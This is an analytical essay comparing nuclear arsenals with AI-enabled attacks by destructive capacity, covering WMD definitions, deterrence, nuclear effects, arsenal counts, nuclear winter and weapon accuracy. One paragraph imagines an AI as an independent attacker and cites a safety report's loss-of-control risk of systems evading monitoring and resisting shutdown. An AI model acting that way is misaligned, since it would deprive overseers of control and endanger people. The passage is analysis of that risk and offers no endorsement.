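# Nuclear arsenals and AI-enabled attacks compared by destructive capacity

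## What is being compared, and by what measures

Nuclear weapons are the most destructive weapons any state has built. The United States dropped two on Japan in 1945, nobody has used one in war since, and nine states now have them. As AI has improved, researchers, officials and company heads have begun to compare it with nuclear weapons, and some expect a sufficiently advanced AI to give its owner more destructive power than any nuclear arsenal does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a nation with sole possession of such an AI might overwhelm the rest as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

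Whether nuclear arsenals or AI-enabled attacks are more destructive depends on the measure. A large nuclear arsenal is very hard to beat in the number of people it could kill. But it is a poor tool for killing one general, out of reach for a group without a state behind it, and close to unusable against an opponent who can fire back. People who disagree about the comparison are often answering different versions of the question. It helps to start with destructive capacity, meaning the harm an actor could inflict with the means it has, and to treat its willingness to inflict that harm separately.

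### Arsenals, AI-enabled attacks and superintelligence

A nuclear arsenal includes warheads, the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them, and the sensors, communications and people a government relies on to detect an attack and order a launch.

An AI-enabled targeted attack is one in which AI finds, chooses or strikes particular targets, by physical or digital means. Examples include a drone that recognises a vehicle and dives at it, and software that breaks into a power station's controls by itself. These attacks vary in how much the machine does without human help. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, reserves the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that both move and pick targets by themselves. Most existing systems don't do both, and the autonomous weapons he identified were mainly stationary and defensive,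 such as a South Korean gun turret.

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but in late 2026 people have begun to apply the word to current systems. On 29 September President Trump ordered US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order gives the new term the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI, so a federal document about super intelligence may be about a chatbot that answers questions about government services.

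Elon Musk declared on 22 November that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* points out that his post named no model and offered no specific evidence. Two days earlier, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, made together with the company's AI, Claude. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Even a major mathematical result does not show that an AI is superior at nearly everything. LeCun's examples are especially relevant here because most weapons have to work in the physical world.

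Superintelligence could still arrive as early as 2027, according to experts cited by Croxton (2026) in *'I was seriously wrong'*. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, says it is already arriving. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, which reports his remark, adds that there is no agreed technical threshold for recognising it. These are forecasts, some of them from people who sell the technology, and any claim about what a superintelligence could destroy is a projection because there are no observed cases.

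### What counts as mass destruction

Governments have long tried to group very different weapons into one class, called "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD). History News Network's *WMD*, citing the historian Robert Whealey, traces the phrase to the London *Times* in 1937 and links it to a German air attack. The attack is usually assumed to be the bombing of Guernica, a Basque town that German and Italian aircraft struck on 26 April of that year in support of Franco's side in the Spanish Civil War. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to 1,654. The attribution is second-hand, and the *Times* writer may have meant bombing in general. On either reading, the name first applied to ordinary explosives dropped from aeroplanes.

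In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect". (Kallenborn's *In Defense of 'WMD'* quotes the text but dates it to 1946.) The definition no longer included conventional bombing, which the phrase had first described, although bombers had levelled whole cities in the meantime. It covers the listed weapons by type and future weapons by the amount of harm they can do, so a new kind of AI-enabled weapon would count only if its destructive effect were comparable.

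American criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction much more broadly. Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to use one without lawful authority, punishable by up to life in prison, or by death if anyone dies. The term covers weapons that spread toxic chemicals, biological agents or dangerous radiation, and also "any destructive device", which can be as small as a single hand grenade. The Ninth Circuit's *Firearms—Unlawful Transportation of Destructive Device*, a federal appeals court's model instruction for juries, reproduces the statutory list of such devices, which includes bombs, grenades, mines, rockets with more than four ounces of propellant, and missiles with an explosive charge above a quarter of an ounce.

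The US military combines the two principles. *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) quotes its definition, which requires a WMD to be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear and capable of "a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". The definition excludes the means of delivery if it is separable from the weapon. That exclusion suits an inventory of warheads but does not suit a comparison of destructive capacity, because a warhead that cannot reach its target cannot destroy it.

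The definitions part company most clearly over two test cases, a hand grenade and an imagined cyberattack that kills 100,000 people by shutting off power and water:

| Definition | Goes by | Hand grenade? | Cyberattack killing 100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1948 | Type, plus comparable effect for new weapons | No | Arguably yes |
| U.S. Code | Type, including any destructive device | Yes | No, unless it was meant to release poison or radiation |
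| US military, in Franklin | Type and amount of harm together | No | No |

The meaning of "weapon of mass destruction" is also still unsettled. In December 2025 Trump designated illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as one. *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Beck, 2025) reports the White House's argument that the drug is "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic", which classifies it by the type of weapon it resembles. In DEA's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration defended the order by citing the number of casualties. In an earlier review that Kallenborn cites, the scholar Seth Carus had found twenty different definitions within the US government alone.

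The WMD label still has consequences. Kallenborn notes that the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict where states may place WMD but do not define the term precisely, so classifying a new weapon as a WMD (he argues that autonomous drone swarms qualify) would change what those treaties forbid. The label also affects public opinion. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll that he cites, 17 percent of respondents favoured American military intervention in Syria, but 63 percent favoured it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its civilians. Conventional weapons were already killing Syrians in large numbers, so the kind of weapon explains at least part of the difference.

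Neither sorting by type nor sorting by harm is enough to measure destructive capacity, though. Kallenborn complains that sorting by type puts an acid attack by one person in the same category as a state's chemical weapons programme. Sorting by harm requires a threshold, and he concedes that one thousand casualties is as arbitrary as two thousand. A casualty threshold also accounts only for the number of victims.

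### Six measures

TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* repeats Bill Gates's warning that AI could become powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths, which would be far more than any war in history. But the figure doesn't show how long the deaths would take, what the attacker would have to spend, or whether anyone could stop the attack. Six measures cover most of what people mean when they call one means of attack more destructive than another.

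- Deaths possible: how many people an actor could kill with everything it has, including those who die later of radiation, hunger or disease.
- Speed: the time from the decision to the harm. A ballistic missile needs minutes and an epidemic needs weeks or months, in which doctors and governments can act.
- Selectivity: how much of the harm falls on the people, objects or functions the attacker meant to hit, and how little on what surrounds them.
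- Cost: the money, skill and materials needed to acquire the means and to use it. In *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film that campaigners against autonomous weapons made, a manufacturer claims that $25 million of drones can wipe out half a city. The number is fiction. What made it alarming was the price, since states can already destroy cities by dearer methods.
- Reliability against a defended opponent: the chance that the attack still works when the other side has air defences, vaccines or backup systems. Some defences are crude. Kallenborn suggests that if killer drones became common, states might simply hang nets everywhere.
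- Usability without retaliation: whether the attacker can strike and expect to escape a ruinous reply. This depends as much on the victim as on the weapon, and also on whether the victim can tell who did it.

The ranking of two weapons can reverse when the measure changes. Kallenborn puts the dead at Nagasaki at between 39,000 and over 50,000, most of them civilians. Suppose an attacker wants to kill one general in a city of that size, and can use either the Nagasaki bomb or a small armed drone that kills the general and two bystanders. The bomb's larger explosion makes it at least 13,000 times as destructive, measured by deaths, but also less selective. One of the drone's three victims is the intended one, against one in 39,000 for the bomb, so the drone is 13,000 times as selective.

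No agreed method combines the six measures into one score. Someone concerned mainly with human extinction will give nearly all the weight to the number of possible deaths, whereas a general planning a war may care more about reliability and retaliation. A ranking would hold for everybody only if one means of attack led on all six measures.

### Deterrence and retaliation

The sixth measure rests on ideas from nuclear strategy. Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by threatening a reply that would cost it more than the attack could gain. In its simplest form, a state holds back when

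p × C > G

where G is what it expects to gain by attacking, C is the damage retaliation would do to it, and p is the probability it gives to that retaliation. If C is a thousand times G, a probability of just over one in a thousand is enough. This is why nuclear threats can work even when nobody is sure that the other side would carry them out. The formula does assume leaders who calculate and who have roughly correct information, and in a crisis they may have neither the calm nor the facts.

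An attacker can try to escape the inequality by destroying the weapons that would be used to retaliate. Strategists call an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, a counterforce strike. It aims to eliminate the opponent's second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 percent of a state's 1,000 warheads, the state could still strike 50 cities with the remaining 50. A counterforce strike therefore has to be almost perfect to be of any use, a much higher standard than most military operations have to meet. States make this difficult by hiding part of their forces on submarines and mobile launchers.

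Under mutual assured destruction, both sides have a secure second strike, so any nuclear attack brings a nuclear reply. Strategic stability is the wider condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. A weapon's effect on stability can't be measured by how many people it kills. One that kills very few people but can locate submarines may upset stability more than another hundred city-destroying bombs would, because it threatens the forces that make retaliation certain.

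Hendrycks and colleagues use the same distinction to sort the "superweapons" that they think AI might bring. Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, for example through a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would remove the deterrent itself, for example by exposing hidden submarines or by stopping every missile launched in reply. In the inequality, a strategic monopoly would push p or C towards zero, while subnuclear dominance would leave both unchanged. Neither exists today. Subnuclear dominance has the added difficulty that a government that had just lost its electricity and water would still have its missiles, and it alone would decide whether the attack deserved a nuclear response.

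### Weapon, designer, attacker

Deterrence works on a decision-maker with something to lose. With AI it is not always clear who that is, because people who call AI a danger on the scale of nuclear war may mean any of three situations.

AI can be the weapon or part of it, steering a drone or breaking into a network while people decide whether to fight and for what aims. Early versions of these systems exist, so their performance and cost can be examined. The people who use them can be deterred like any other attackers, provided the victim can identify them.

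AI can also design weapons. Its work is then finished before the attack begins, and the deaths come from what it helped to make, such as a pathogen or a better missile. Hendrycks and colleagues have this in mind when they write that superintelligence is "not merely a new weapon" and would speed up all later military innovation. The fair test is the difference between what an actor could do with the AI's help and what it could have done without it. For a terrorist group, the difference might be large. For a nuclear power, some of it might go into the nuclear arsenal itself, and a comparison of AI with warheads would miss it. A design still needs factories, materials and testing before it can hurt anyone.

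The AI could also be the attacker itself, pursuing aims that no human gave it. According to Outlook India's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a risk if future systems learn to evade monitoring, follow long-term plans and resist shutdown. It finds that current systems cannot do these things well enough to cause a loss of control. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. An AI attacker would have no cities to threaten with retaliation, and whether it would have anything else to threaten is an open question.

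## How nuclear weapons destroy, and how much existing arsenals could

Nuclear arsenals are the benchmark for AI-enabled attacks, whatever role AI plays in them, but the arsenals' destructive capacity is known less exactly than many people assume. A nuclear explosion harms people through blast, heat, prompt radiation, fallout and, if enough cities burn, soot that cools the climate. Blast kills within seconds, and engineers can predict it fairly well. Soot would kill over years and could kill more people than all the other effects combined, but scientists have disagreed about it since the 1980s. Any estimate of what the world's arsenals could do therefore depends heavily on whether it includes the effects of soot.

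### From blast to fallout

The yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy it releases, expressed as the equivalent weight of TNT in thousands of tonnes (kilotons) or millions of tonnes (megatons). The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons and the Nagasaki bomb about 21. In *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), the standard American handbook, Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan estimate that about half the energy of an explosion in the air goes into blast, a little over a third into heat, and the rest into radiation.

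The blast is a wave of compressed air moving outwards. At five pounds per square inch above normal air pressure, it knocks down most houses, and the people inside die mainly because the buildings fall on them. Hills and large structures weaken the blast in some directions.

Heat arrives before the blast wave because it travels at the speed of light. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, describes heat burning people and igniting materials kilometres from the explosion, although anything opaque in between gives some protection. The blast wave then blows out some of the fires and starts others in the wreckage. Researchers still don't understand this interaction well. Where there is enough to burn, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, as they did in Hiroshima, with a rising column of hot air that pulls in wind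 from every side.

A nuclear explosion releases prompt radiation, mostly gamma rays and neutrons, within the first minute. Air absorbs this radiation, so its lethal range grows only slowly as weapons get more powerful. At Hiroshima, it killed people who had survived the blast. With a one-megaton weapon, almost anyone close enough to receive a fatal dose would die first from the blast or burns.

Fallout becomes a serious danger when a weapon explodes on or near the ground. The explosion lifts soil and pulverised buildings into the air as radioactive particles. The heavier particles fall downwind within about 24 hours, while finer ones travel around the world. As a rule of thumb, the radiation falls to a tenth with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour. People who stay in a solid building for those two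 days can avoid most of the dose. Fallout is also hard to aim. In 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat roughly 130 kilometres away, and one of them died.

Nobody knows how many people the two bombs of 1945 killed. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Counting the Dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020), found that the estimates fall into two groups. American investigators in the 1940s arrived at about 70,000 dead in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. A Japanese-led effort in the 1970s arrived at about 140,000 and 70,000 by the end of 1945. Much of the gap comes from uncertainty about who was in the cities that day, since soldiers, commuting workers and conscripted Korean labourers were hard to count and the fires had burnt many of the records. (Kallenborn's range for Nagasaki belongs with the lower group.)

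In both groups, the larger bomb, dropped on Nagasaki, killed about half as many people as the Hiroshima bomb. Nagasaki's hills shielded part of the city, and the bomb missed its aim point. Yield is therefore a poor guide to deaths, even for two similar weapons that the same air force dropped three days apart.

### Why ten small warheads beat one large one

Yield is a better guide to the area a weapon can devastate, although even there the relation is not proportional. A shock wave spreads in all directions, so the volume of air in which it exceeds a given pressure grows in proportion to the yield. The radius of that volume grows only with the cube root:

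R = R₁ × Y^(1/3)

Here Y is the yield in megatons and R₁ is the radius for a one-megaton weapon. A city is roughly flat, so the damage depends on the area of a circle with radius R, which is proportional to the yield to the power two-thirds. Much of a large weapon's extra energy goes into the sky, or into the area near the centre that a smaller weapon would also have destroyed.

Equivalent megatonnage (EMT) builds this into a score for a whole arsenal. For N warheads of the same yield,

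EMT = N × Y^(2/3)

Suppose one country has ten one-megaton warheads and another has a hundred 100-kiloton warheads. Both have 10 megatons in total, but the second can devastate more than twice the area. Each 100-kiloton warhead can devastate about 0.215 times the area of a one-megaton warhead, so a hundred of them are equivalent to about 21.5 one-megaton warheads. If a one-megaton airburst flattens most houses out to 7 kilometres, a 100-kiloton one does so out to about 3.2 kilometres. Provided the circles don't overlap, the ten large warheads would flatten most houses across 1,540 square kilometres, and the hundred small ones across 3,300. The largest nuclear explosion ever, a Soviet test of about 50 megatons in 1961, is equivalent by this measure to only 13.6 one-megaton warheads. Sixty-three 100-kiloton warheads could devastate the same area with an eighth of the energy.

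Equivalent megatonnage (EMT) underrates the fires that large weapons start, because in clear air the reach of heat grows faster with yield than the reach of blast does. It also measures area without accounting for how many people live there. It is still far better than adding up megatons or counting warheads as if they were all alike.

The choice of measure makes a large difference for the American stockpile. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), the annual count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the 3,700 usable American warheads by type and yield. With every adjustable weapon at its highest setting, their yields total between 670 and 780 megatons. (The total is a range because the list doesn't divide one group of bombs between a 400-kiloton type and a 50-kiloton type.) Their equivalent megatonnage (EMT), which reflects the area they could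 devastate, is between 1,100 and 1,250. Using the lower figures, the stockpile equals about 45,000 Hiroshima bombs in energy but only about 18,000 in area, so the popular practice of counting arsenals in "Hiroshimas" by energy overstates the area they could devastate by a factor of more than two.

### The arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. About 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles for potential use. The others are retired and awaiting dismantlement.

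| State | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Total, with retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

"Deployed" means on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), counting for the Federation of American Scientists, give the same total but only 3,912 deployed. That is also SIPRI's figure for a year earlier, and SIPRI attributes most of its increase to a reassessment of Russian deployments, so the two counts probably differ because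 of bookkeeping. All these numbers are estimates, and those for Chinese and Indian deployments are especially uncertain.

The world total has fallen only because Russia and the United States have been taking apart retired weapons. But the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

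No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (meant for long-range attack on the other's homeland) on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its inspections, up to 18 a year, stopped in 2020 with the pandemic, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine the two countries relied mostly on their own intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

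New START expired in February 2026. Russian officials said Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. In the arms-control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, they promised talks on reducing risks but announced no limits. China wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it accepts a limit on its own arsenal.

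Without the treaty, deployed forces could grow quickly, because neither country would need to build new warheads. The United States has 1,930 warheads in reserve. Its submarine missiles carry an average of four or five warheads each, though an earlier treaty counted each missile as carrying eight. In the 1960s, American officials studied how much destructive capacity extra warheads would add.

### How much is enough

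Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted a way to refuse requests for more weapons. He defined "assured destruction" as the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still inflict a fixed level of damage on the Soviet Union. In 1965 he set that level at a quarter to a third of the population and about two-thirds of industry. By 1968 he had lowered it to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. The threshold is close to the point where his analysts had noticed that additional warheads stopped making much difference, and the fractions don't follow from any theory of deterrence.

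Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for McNamara, published the calculation in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). It assumes a Soviet population of 247 million and counts the one-megaton equivalents that reach their targets. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides the additional deaths in each row by the additional warheads.

| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Soviet dead | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per additional warhead |
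|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% | 150,000 |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% | 55,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% | 32,500 |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% | 17,500 |

The first hundred warheads hit the biggest cities, and later ones hit smaller and smaller towns. After 400, hardly any concentrated industry is left to hit, so doubling the number to 800 destroys only one more percent of industry.

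The figures are probably too low for any given number of warheads, because they leave out deaths from fire. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) documents how American planners calculated blast damage for decades but left out fire, which they thought too hard to predict. Including it would raise the deaths in every row, but each additional warhead would still add fewer deaths, because a country has only so many large cities.

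About 970 American warheads are on submarines today. If they have the same mix of yields as the submarine stockpile as a whole, they total about 270 EMT, which would satisfy McNamara's 1968 criterion if they all reached their targets. Some wouldn't, because some submarines are in port at any time and some missiles would fail. Even so, one part of one country's deployed force is in the range he considered sufficient against a superpower. States keep more weapons partly as insurance against losing some to a first strike, and partly because they aim many of them at the other side's weapons. Doubling an arsenal may matter a good deal for those purposes, but it would far less than double the number of people the arsenal could kill.

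### Soot and famine

McNamara's table includes only deaths in the country under attack. In the 1980s several groups of scientists argued that a large nuclear war would also kill people far from any explosion. Burning cities produce black soot. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, above the weather. In a nuclear winter, this soot blocks sunlight, the ground cools, and harvests fail.

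Modern climate models support the second half of this chain, in which soot cools the climate. Coupe and colleagues (2019) simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, summer temperatures stayed below freezing over much of the northern hemisphere. An older model with a different design gave similar results.

The most cited estimate of the deaths is by Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Global Food Insecurity and Famine*. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, passed the resulting weather to models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people the remaining food could support. Four of the six cases give the range:

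| Warheads used on cities | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons, India and Pakistan | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 100 kilotons, India and Pakistan | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons, India and Pakistan | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons, United States, Russia and others | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

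Calories from the world's crops fall by about 7 percent within five years in the smallest case and by about 90 percent in the largest. The last column assumes that international trade in food stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that governments divide the food so that as many people as possible get just enough to live on. Real governments might be worse at sharing food, though they might also be better at finding other food.

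Some of the wars in the table are larger than today's arsenals make likely. India and Pakistan have 360 warheads between them, so they could not fire 500. The largest case uses more warheads than all nine states currently have deployed. But soot would not fall in proportion to the number of warheads, because the densest cities come first on a target list. Halving the Indian and Pakistani total from 500 warheads to 250 lowers the soot by only about a fifth.

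The bigger dispute is about the first half of the chain, which is how much soot a burning city makes and how high it rises. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, modelled the case of a hundred 15-kiloton warheads. They simulated the fires instead of assuming an amount of soot, and found that only a small fraction of the soot reached the stratosphere, too little to cause serious cooling. Alan Robock, one of the scientists behind the famine estimates, and two colleagues objected that Reisner's team had picked a lightly built suburb with far less to burn than an Indian or Pakistani city centre, and had run the fire for too short a time. Reisner's team stood by its result. In 2020 Wagman and colleagues, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, found that the answer depended strongly on how much fuel the city contained. The two earlier results might therefore each be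 right for different cities.

Schiff's newsletter series *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations by Torres and colleagues (2020) of smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017. The smoke absorbed sunlight and warmed the air around it, which carried it high into the stratosphere. This is good evidence that soot can lift itself once it is high enough, but it doesn't establish whether a city fire would get soot to that starting height.

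In 2025 the National Academies reviewed the effects of nuclear war, from the explosion to the harvest, but did not estimate the number of deaths. Their committee ran no models of its own, and its assignment excluded radioactive fallout. It proposed that future studies examine four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It noted that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield weapons, which no longer exist in such numbers. Some had also assumed that a state would fire its whole arsenal, but the committee thought it more likely to fire about half. The committee found the largest uncertainties in the fires and the human response, and warned that uncertainty accumulates at every step. The Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that speakers at the launch asked researchers to spend less effort on extreme cases and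 more on the "realm of possible outcomes". A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

The arsenals could directly kill hundreds of millions of people, an estimate that rests on fairly solid physics. Billions of deaths are a real possibility, but only if attackers aim at cities, the cities burn fiercely, and the soot rises. A war in which most warheads fell on missile fields and remote bases might produce much less soot, though more fallout.

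### Schelling's ice pick

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the modern theory of deterrence, did not think numbers of this size were what set nuclear weapons apart. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling (1966) writes that against people who cannot defend themselves, nuclear weapons can do little that "cannot be done with an ice pick". He points out that Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and that the United States could probably have exterminated its population with ordinary bombs, blockade and invasion. This would have been slow and gruesome, but the United States had the money and the equipment to do it.

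The 1994 Rwandan genocide gives some support to this claim. Killers armed largely with machetes and clubs murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, more than the highest estimates of deaths from the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings combined.

According to Schelling, the first thing nuclear weapons changed was the speed of destruction. Killing a nation by hand takes many people months, during which they may lose the will to continue or their leaders may change their minds. He doubted that Americans would have had the persistence to do it to the Japanese once the war was won. A nuclear war could be over within the time a person can stay awake, leaving hardly any time for reflection or bargaining. He could therefore imagine his own country killing 200 million Russians, though he could not imagine it killing 80 million Japanese. If nuclear bombs could fall only one per day,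 he argued, the destruction might eventually be the same, but the war would resemble a huge terror campaign, with time to negotiate between cities.

The other change is that a country no longer has to defeat the enemy's army before it can destroy the enemy's cities. Through most of history, that army stood in the way. In the First World War, the Germans could not have attacked French civilians by the million without first breaking the Allied lines. The V-2 rocket could get past all of Britain's defences, but its explosive charge was too small to decide the war. Nuclear missiles can destroy cities on the first day of a war, and the losing side can fire them too, so winning no longer protects a country from destruction.

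Schelling also argued that the power to hurt that such weapons provide works best as a threat, while the victim still has something to save, whereas brute force is used to take something directly. In a June 1962 speech, McNamara proposed that even in a nuclear war the United States should strike military forces and hold back from cities, so that the Soviet Union would have a reason to spare American ones. McNamara presented this as a return to conventional military thinking. Schelling rejected the comparison, arguing that earlier armies had fought each other first because they had no choice.

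Schelling made the ice-pick argument before the research on nuclear winter, so he could not have accounted for its findings. If the larger soot estimates are right, nuclear weapons differ from ice picks in scale as well as in speed, because they could ruin harvests on other continents and threaten countries that have no part in the war. His argument still holds for the people under direct attack.

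Comparing another weapon with a nuclear arsenal takes more than counting the people it could kill. A million armed drones might be able to kill tens of millions of people who had no defences and nowhere to go, but a million men with rifles could do the same, given time. To match what is distinctive about a nuclear arsenal, the drones would have to reach those people while the victim's armed forces were still intact and fighting, and kill them within hours, before the defenders could adapt or the attacker's government could reconsider. If the attacker also wanted to coerce its opponent, the opponent would have to believe the threat beforehand, which is easier with a weapon that destroyed two cities in 1945 than with one that nobody has seen work.

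Passing that test would not make it safe to attack a nuclear power unless a counterforce strike had first removed its ability to retaliate. Schelling compares nuclear powers to two gunfighters in a Western town. Either can kill the other, but if one draws fast enough, he kills his opponent and survives.

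## How accuracy and target selection replace explosive power

Schelling's gunfighter needs only a few grams of gunpowder because he can see his opponent and shoot straight. More accurate bombs and missiles likewise need less explosive power, and the tradeoff follows a simple formula. So far, AI has helped less with accuracy than with finding targets, which it does much faster than people can.

### The price of a miss

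Engineers usually express a weapon's accuracy as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the weapons land. The lethal radius, R, is the distance at which an explosion still destroys the target. If misses scatter evenly in every direction, with small ones commoner than large ones in the usual bell-curve pattern, the chance that one weapon destroys its target is

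P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance of failure is 50 percent. When the lethal radius is twice the CEP, the exponent is 4 and the chance of failure falls to 6.25 percent.

| Lethal radius divided by CEP | Chance of destroying the target |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 99.8% |

Halving a weapon's circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of shots land, can raise the chance of destroying a target from 50 to 94 percent. Doubling the lethal radius has the same effect, but takes eight times the yield under the cube-root rule for blast. By the same rule, a weapon ten times as accurate can do the job with a thousandth of the explosive. This is one reason nuclear warheads have shrunk. The American Titan II missile of the 1960s, which could easily miss by a kilometre, carried a nine-megaton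 warhead. Today's Minuteman III lands much closer and carries warheads of roughly 300 kilotons.

The effect on conventional bombing was even larger. In 1943 American bombers over Europe had a CEP of about a kilometre. If a bomb had to land within 30 metres of a generator hall to wreck it, each bomb had about one chance in 1,600 of succeeding, and about 3,700 bombs were needed for a 90 percent chance of wrecking the hall. Nearly all of them would have landed on something else, often houses. A single satellite-guided bomb with a CEP of 10 metres has a 99.8 percent chance of wrecking the same hall.

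The formula leaves out weapons that malfunction or that defenders shoot down. Defenders can also raise the CEP again. By 2024 Russian jamming had made American satellite-guided artillery shells so inaccurate that Ukraine largely stopped firing them. The formula also applies only if the target is where the attacker thinks it is.

Accuracy can replace explosive power only when the target is a single point. If the target is a city's whole population, accuracy doesn't reduce the explosive power needed until someone has broken the city down into a list of points.

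### What Ogarkov meant

Nikolai Ogarkov, who headed the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, thought that accuracy was bringing conventional weapons close to nuclear ones. In a 1984 interview he warned that progress in conventional weapons was "making them almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction". Conventional weapons could not kill nearly as many people, but FitzGerald (1987), in *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs*, reviewed Soviet military writing of the period and found that officers were comparing the two kinds of weapon by their tasks, their ranges and the targets they could hit.

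The tasks for precise conventional weapons included destroying airfields, command posts, communications and nuclear missiles far behind the front, which armies had previously expected to require nuclear weapons. One Soviet general put the range of missiles with conventional warheads at up to 2,500 kilometres. Another writer said that an attacker who didn't use nuclear weapons would face fewer political complications, have no radioactive ground for its own troops to cross, and gain more surprise, because precise weapons need no ranging shots.

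Ogarkov's interest in these weapons followed from his view of nuclear ones. FitzGerald's earlier study, *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (1986), quotes him telling reporters in 1983 that only "adventurists and suicides" could gamble on a nuclear first strike, since retaliation would always follow. A weapon that achieved the same military result as a nuclear warhead without provoking a nuclear reply would therefore be more useful to a general. Ogarkov also had a motive to argue strongly for such weapons, because he had been lobbying for new technology since 1971.

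The wars in Vietnam and Iraq showed that accuracy can replace explosive power for some tasks. American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam hundreds of times from 1965 onwards without bringing it down, until a single raid with laser-guided bombs did so in May 1972. In 1991, guided bombs were only about 8 percent of those American aircraft dropped, but they wrecked much of Iraq's air defence and command system, and the ground war that followed lasted a hundred hours.

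Precise weapons have had less impressive results over whole wars. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 before Serbia gave up Kosovo. Russia has fired thousands of precise missiles at Ukraine since 2022 without defeating it. Soviet writers expected the new weapons to help an army defeat its enemy and occupy the country, which still takes soldiers on the ground. Ogarkov himself called the Ground Troops "in essence, the basic branch" of the Soviet forces in 1982.

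### Five steps to a strike

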